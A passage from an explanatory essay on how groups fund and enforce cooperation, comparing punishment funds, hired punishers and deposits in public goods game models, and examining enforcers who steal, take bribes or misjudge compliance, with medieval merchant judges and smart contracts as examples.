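Committers need smaller shares because they spend money only when they meet someone to punish, while fund payers always pay 2. For the same reason, a fund is stable against plain cooperators only if the fine for not paying exceeds the fee. Any fine for not committing is enough to make committers stable, since they spend nothing on punishment when everyone around them has committed.

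When Sasaki and colleagues combined defectors, plain cooperators, fund payers and committers in one population, it always ended up with either everyone committing or everyone defecting. About 65% of the possible starting mixes led to everyone committing. Fund payers could never withstand competition from committers, who fulfil the same duties at a lower cost.

That 65% does not mean that committers usually prevail in practice, because a population without any enforcement starts with everyone defecting. A lone committer there earns −3, since cooperating costs 1 and punishing the next person costs 2, while the defectors earn about 0. The copying rule from earlier gives the following chances that a single newcomer takes over a population of 100 with β = 0.1:

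| Newcomer | Existing population | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Committer | defectors | about 1 in 6,800 |
| Fund payer | defectors | about 1 in 47,000 |
| Committer | fund payers | 18% |

Committers are therefore unlikely to replace defectors directly, but they do well once a fund exists, so Sasaki and colleagues expect deposits to develop from an established fund. However, the fund would have to arise first, and a fund is even less likely than a deposit system to arise among defectors.

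Something else has to get the fund started, and in the model by Sigmund and colleagues it is the freedom to stay out, which the deposit model doesn't include. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, note that funds rarely emerge in large populations even when people can stay out. In their model, a matching fund that rewards cooperation can lead a population from free riding to pool punishment, especially if it also rewards people for paying into the punishment fund. The rewards eventually disappear.

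Together, the models suggest a sequence in which rewards start a punishment fund and deposits then replace it, though no single model covers the whole sequence. A government or other outside body could skip these steps by requiring everyone to make a deposit. Sasaki and colleagues point out that their committers would then no longer need to pledge to punish. But such a body would already have much of the power that the players were trying to create.

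### Does the deposit combine the advantages of both?

Sasaki and colleagues claim that their deposit offers "both the efficiency of peer punishment and the stability of pool punishment". The efficiency claim holds if the institution costs nothing to run, but someone has to hold the deposits and check who cooperated and who punished, even when everyone behaves. If the institution kept a fee share φ of 10% from a deposit of 3.5, each committer would lose 0.35 per game. This is much less than the 2 that fund payers pay, and committers could still replace them.

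Sasaki and colleagues also considered a fund that refunds unspent money. The more it returned, the closer its members came to earning as much as committers. A deposit's advantage therefore depends on how much of the fund's cost is fixed, such as police wages, and on whether the institution holding the deposits can avoid similar expenses. Committers also need money to tie up, and the model's payoffs don't reflect this requirement.

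The claim about stability is weaker. A committer who cooperates but would never punish gets the deposit back as long as there is nobody to punish. These members then earn the same as committers who would punish, so they can become more common by chance, just as plain cooperators do among peer punishers. A fund doesn't have this problem, because members have either paid or not paid before the game begins.

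Deposits limit the damage because a silent member who starts to defect loses the deposit, so the danger comes mainly from people who have not committed. With the fines above, defectors from outside can spread only if fewer than one in six members would still punish them. As these defectors spread, silent members start to lose their deposits whenever they fail to punish, which gives the genuine committers an advantage over them again. Whether this happens quickly enough to save cooperation is an open question.

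The paper recognises this weakness and suggests that committers should have to prove they are willing to punish, perhaps through inspections that could come at any time. A police force can do this by holding drills, but it is harder to see how a country could prove in peacetime that it would impose sanctions on an ally.

Committers also fine people who never agreed to anything, including those who cooperate. Gerber and Wichardt's rule that everyone must join avoids this, but it means one person can block the agreement by refusing. If the good can be withheld, a gentler solution is to let only those who have paid a deposit take part. Shichijo and colleagues, whose work Sasaki and colleagues describe, found in theory and in an experiment that this overcame the difficulty of getting everyone to join.

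Cherry and McEvoy's experiments show that a deposit can make people contribute, but they did not ask anyone to pledge to punish. Until someone tests such a pledge, the case for this type of deposit rests on the model. The three ways of paying for enforcement compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | Cost when everyone cooperates | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing fund | all members, with fines for those who don't pay | before every game | the full fee | an idle enforcer can use up much of the gain, or all of it |
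| Hired punisher | any members who volunteer | before the game, with a refund if they raise too little | the price of hiring | members may wait for others to pay, especially if the price is high |
| Deposit to cooperate and punish | all committers | before the game, with a refund afterwards | any fee, plus the loss of the money's use | hard to start, and members who would never punish go unnoticed |

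## Whether the enforcer can be relied on

Funds, hired punishers and deposits all depend on an enforcer that follows its own rules. According to Salizzoni and colleagues, whoever holds the deposits has to see what each player did and who has paid, keep the money, follow a refund rule announced before play begins, and remain solvent. Solvency should be the easiest of these, because nobody gets back more than they paid in, but an honest holder could still lose the deposits by lending or investing them.

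Salizzoni and colleagues concede that their scheme "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". In the five-player example, each player would gain 6 by breaking the agreement, and a deposit of 7 removes that temptation. But whoever holds the five deposits has 35 that it could keep. The players need to trust only one party, and they can choose one with a good record, but if it fails they all lose their deposits.

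Deposits that build up over many rounds give the holder more reason to keep them, because it has the most money just before the last round, when its business with the group is about to end. If it has no other clients, it loses nothing by keeping the money. Players who foresee this won't pay in, and cooperation unravels as it would without deposits. A game with a known end therefore needs a holder that expects to stay in business after the game is over.

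### If the holder keeps the money

Suppose the holder returns an honest player's deposit of 7 with probability s, and players who break the agreement always lose theirs. If the other four contribute, a player who contributes gets 30 − 7(1 − s) on average, and one who breaks the agreement gets 29. Contributing is better only if s is above 6/7, or about 86%. The calculation is the same as for the fee share φ, with the chance of theft, 1 − s, in its place.

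At 85%, everyone would break the agreement and end up with 13, so nobody joins. Theft does more harm by discouraging contributions than through the money lost, because a player who expects to lose the deposit anyway has little reason to earn it back. If the players could still count on one another to contribute, joining would be worth 26.5 even at 50%.

Players who doubt the holder therefore need a larger deposit. If each player deposits 10, the most they can afford, contributing is better as long as the chance of an honest refund is above 60%. But the holder could then steal 50 instead of 35.

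### If the enforcer takes bribes

In this example, a player who breaks the agreement still comes out ahead if they can get their deposit back for a bribe of less than 6. Suppose the holder accepts a bribe of 3 with probability p and otherwise keeps the player's deposit of 7. Breaking the agreement then costs 7 − 4p on average, which is less than the 6 it saves if p is above 1/4, so the deposit can fail to deter the player even if the holder refuses most bribes.

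Letting the holder keep forfeited deposits would remove its reason to sell them back for less than 7. But the holder, like Williamson's supplier, would then have a reason to rule against honest players. Salizzoni and colleagues' theorem holds whether forfeited deposits go to the holder or to the other players, so it doesn't show which danger is greater.

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*, studied bribery among players who copy one another. Groups of five play a public goods game in which contributing costs 1 and the total is tripled and shared. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.5 into a punishment fund, and each of them fines every defector in the group 0.5. A defector can bribe a punisher to avoid that punisher's fine. The results depend on how much the defector pays, how much the punisher receives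 and how often a bribe goes through:

| Defector pays | Punisher receives | Bribes succeed | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% of the time | about 25% plain cooperators, 20% defectors, 55% punishers |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | always | about 80% punishers, 20% defectors |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | always | endless cycles |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 80% of the time | cycles that grow wider |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | always | everyone defects |

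Without bribes, everyone in this model would end up defecting, because the fund doesn't fine second-order free riders. Bribes give punishers an income when defectors are common, which keeps some punishers in the population. Liu and colleagues conclude that corruption can stabilise cooperation.

That conclusion depends on an odd assumption. In both stable cases, the punisher receives eight times what the defector pays. If k is the share of bribes that succeed, the condition for a stable mix is

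(1 − k) × fine + k × bribe paid < k × bribe received.

If the punisher receives only what the defector pays, cooperation can never be stable, and at best it collapses and recovers in a repeating cycle.

Players in a laboratory experiment contributed 25% less when they could bribe the enforcer, or about 1.4 points less out of the 10 each started with. Muthukrishna (2018) describes the experiment, conducted with Patrick Francois and others, in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*. One member of each group served as leader and could use taxes to punish the rest. In some games, the others could also offer the leader money. For each player, the leader then chose whether to punish, accept the offer or do nothing.

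Giving leaders more power to punish roughly doubled the odds that a leader would accept a bribe, because players had more to fear from refusing to pay. The leader's share of the public good was also small compared with a bribe from every player.

In the 2022 model in *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors*, whether corruption reduces contributions depends on how inclined cooperators and defectors are to bribe. The laboratory result may exaggerate what a permanent enforcer would do, since the experimenters chose a new leader every round and no leader had a reputation to protect.

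### If the enforcer misjudges who complied

An honest enforcer can still make mistakes. Wrongly refunding cheats and wrongly refusing honest players raise the necessary deposit equally, as shown earlier, but only the second mistake lowers the value of joining. In the five-player example:

| Cheats wrongly refunded | Honest players wrongly refused | Deposit must exceed | Gain from joining at that deposit |
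|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6 | 10 |
| 20% | 0% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 7.5 | 9.25 |
| 0% | 20% | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 15% | 15% | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The middle three rows require the same deposit, but honest players do best when all the errors favour the accused. If the holder can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other by the same amount, it should give players the benefit of the doubt and ask for a deposit large enough to make up for the breaches it fails to punish.

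Errors matter more when deposits build up over many rounds, because the holder judges each player again every round. If it wrongly records a breach 1% of the time, an honest player has almost a 10% chance of losing the whole stake over ten rounds. A player who knows the stake is gone also has no reason to cooperate in the last round.

### Judges with business to lose

An enforcer that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model of this, inspired by the judges who settled merchants' disputes in medieval Europe. The traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. A private judge keeps records but can't force anyone to pay. Each trade goes as follows:

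1. Each trader can pay the judge to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If both have asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
3. A trader who has been cheated can pay to complain, but only if they paid in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

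A cheat pays the damages voluntarily, because refusing would end all profitable trade. Suppose the traders play the running game, asking the judge and making a complaint each cost 0.5, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. The damages must cost the cheat 1 to remove the gain from cheating. The victim then receives 0.5, which just covers the complaint. Each later trade is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the cheat will pay if 0.5γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 1, which means γ ≥ 2/3. Compensation can therefore work without a court that can seize money, as long as traders value their future business enough.

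Milgrom and colleagues then let the judge demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to report a false unpaid judgment. Traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time. A trader who pays therefore has no future worth protecting and might as well cheat at once, which earns at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A trader who refuses misses one trade but keeps all the later ones, which are worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ). If γ is at least 3/4, refusing is better however small the bribe. The judge then gets no bribe and loses that trader's fee, so the judge has no reason to make the threat, even if nobody else hears of it.

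The possibility of extortion raises the required γ from 2/3 to 3/4. The model doesn't cover bribes from guilty traders who want the judge to hide an unpaid judgment. Milgrom and colleagues expect these bribes to be the hardest to prevent.

Historians also dispute the medieval example that Milgrom and colleagues drew from the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* adds that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant, the code these judges supposedly applied, ever existed as such. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that private judges worked in practice, although the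 model shows that they could have.

### Enforcement for profit

In *Economic Governance 2* (2007), the economist Avinash Dixit models the bribe that Milgrom and colleagues left out. An intermediary sells traders information about their partners' past behaviour for a fee F per trade, but it can also take a bribe from a client's partner to let the partner cheat. In the running game, the partner gains 1 by cheating, so it would pay at most 1. By taking the bribe, the intermediary would lose the client's future fees, worth F/r, where r is the discount rate (1/γ − 1). It therefore stays honest only if F is at least r.

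The fee can't be too high either, or clients would have too little to lose by cheating. In the running game, F can be at most 1 − r. With r = 0.1, any fee between 0.1 and 0.9 works, and with r above 0.5 none does. A group that hires the intermediary can keep the fee near 0.1, while a monopolist would charge 0.9.

Deposits have a similar range of workable fees. If clients would learn of a theft and leave, a holder that steals gets nD once but loses the φnD it would have earned every round by staying honest. It does at least as well by staying honest when φ is at least 1 − γ. In the five-player example with deposits of 7, the players contribute only if φ is below 1/7, so the holder's γ must be above 6/7. With γ = 0.9, a fee share of 10% to 14% keeps the players contributing and the holder honest. A holder that charges no fee has no future income to lose by stealing, so a free service is not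 necessarily the safest.

Dixit finds that an intermediary that punishes cheats can charge more than one that only provides information, and more than its service is worth to society. Suppose honest trade pays each trader 3 and mutual cheating pays 1, so honesty is worth 2 to each trader. Once everyone else is a client, a trader without protection can't get the 1, because partners can cheat them without fear of punishment. Their best alternative is not to trade, which pays 0, so the enforcer can charge up to 3. At that fee, traders are worse off than when everyone cheated, but no trader can do better by leaving alone.

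Organised crime often provides protection where the state does not. *From Wild West to the Godfather* argues that a mafia always has an incentive to prey on unprotected property, because this raises demand for its services. Players should therefore be wary of an enforcer that can harm people who decline to hire it. A deposit holder lacks this power if it can access only the money people have chosen to deposit.

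Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, consider a ruler who can seize people's income. An employer promises to pay a worker for a task that costs the worker C and produces V, and the ruler could take a share ψ of what they have. Without coercive enforcement, the arrangement lasts only if

(1 + ψ)C ≤ (V − C)/r.

The left side combines the employer's temptation not to pay with the ruler's temptation to take the money, and the right side is the value of future cooperation. If C = 10, V = 15 and r = 0.4, the arrangement survives only if the ruler can take no more than a quarter. When the ruler also enforces contracts by force, better enforcement increases the worker's effort only if the ruler's power to take income is limited. Aldashev and Zanarone find the same pattern in data on countries' development.

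### Letting the players watch

An enforcer's reputation depends on clients finding out what it has done. The bribery experiment tested two kinds of transparency. Players saw either how much the leader had contributed or everything the leader had done, including taking bribes. The researchers also varied the leader's power to punish and how much the public good returned. Converted to points out of 10, contributions changed by roughly these amounts:

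| Conditions | Effect of allowing bribery | Then showing the leader's contribution | Or showing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low returns | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Strong leader, low returns | −1.7 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Weak leader, high returns | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Strong leader, high returns | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

When returns were low, full transparency nearly reversed the damage if the leader was strong but did nothing if the leader was weak. In the weak-leader case, showing only the leader's contribution made matters worse. Muthukrishna suggests that in such conditions people learn from transparency that others contribute little and take bribes, so they do the same.

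These players could monitor their leader but not dismiss them, and the next leader was chosen at random. Depositors who see their holder cheat can switch to another, which should make monitoring more effective, though they still can't recover money already lost.

### Code that releases the money

A smart contract is a program on a shared digital ledger, such as a blockchain, that can hold money and pay it out when conditions written into it are met. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest using one as the intermediary, including among artificial agents that bargain repeatedly but cannot make long-term commitments.

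Such a program can carry out three of the holder's four duties. It can keep the money, apply the refund rule and remain solvent, if the code has no errors and nobody can change it. The five players could not negotiate a refund after they had all broken the agreement. But nobody could correct an unfair result either, such as a player losing the deposit because a network fault made their payment arrive a minute late.

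The remaining duty is to observe who complied. A smart contract can check what the ledger records, such as whether a payment arrived before a deadline or whether a particular account approved a transaction, but it needs a report from a person, a sensor or an organisation to establish whether a factory cut its emissions or a builder repaired a roof. The program will pay out even if that report is false. Whoever supplies the report can't steal the deposits directly, but can still make mistakes or take bribes. In the five-player example, a player who broke the agreement would still pay up to 6 for a report that they had kept it.

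Smart contracts are therefore most reliable when the contributions are themselves payments on the ledger. But in a single round, an assurance contract can handle such payments without a deposit. Deposits held by code are more useful when players make payments over many rounds out of money they have not yet earned, because the program can check every contribution but can't collect the later ones at the start. For emission cuts and other work outside the ledger, the players still need someone they can trust to report what happened. Salizzoni and colleagues leave open how well their scheme would work with an unreliable intermediary, and how far smart contracts could replace intermediaries.
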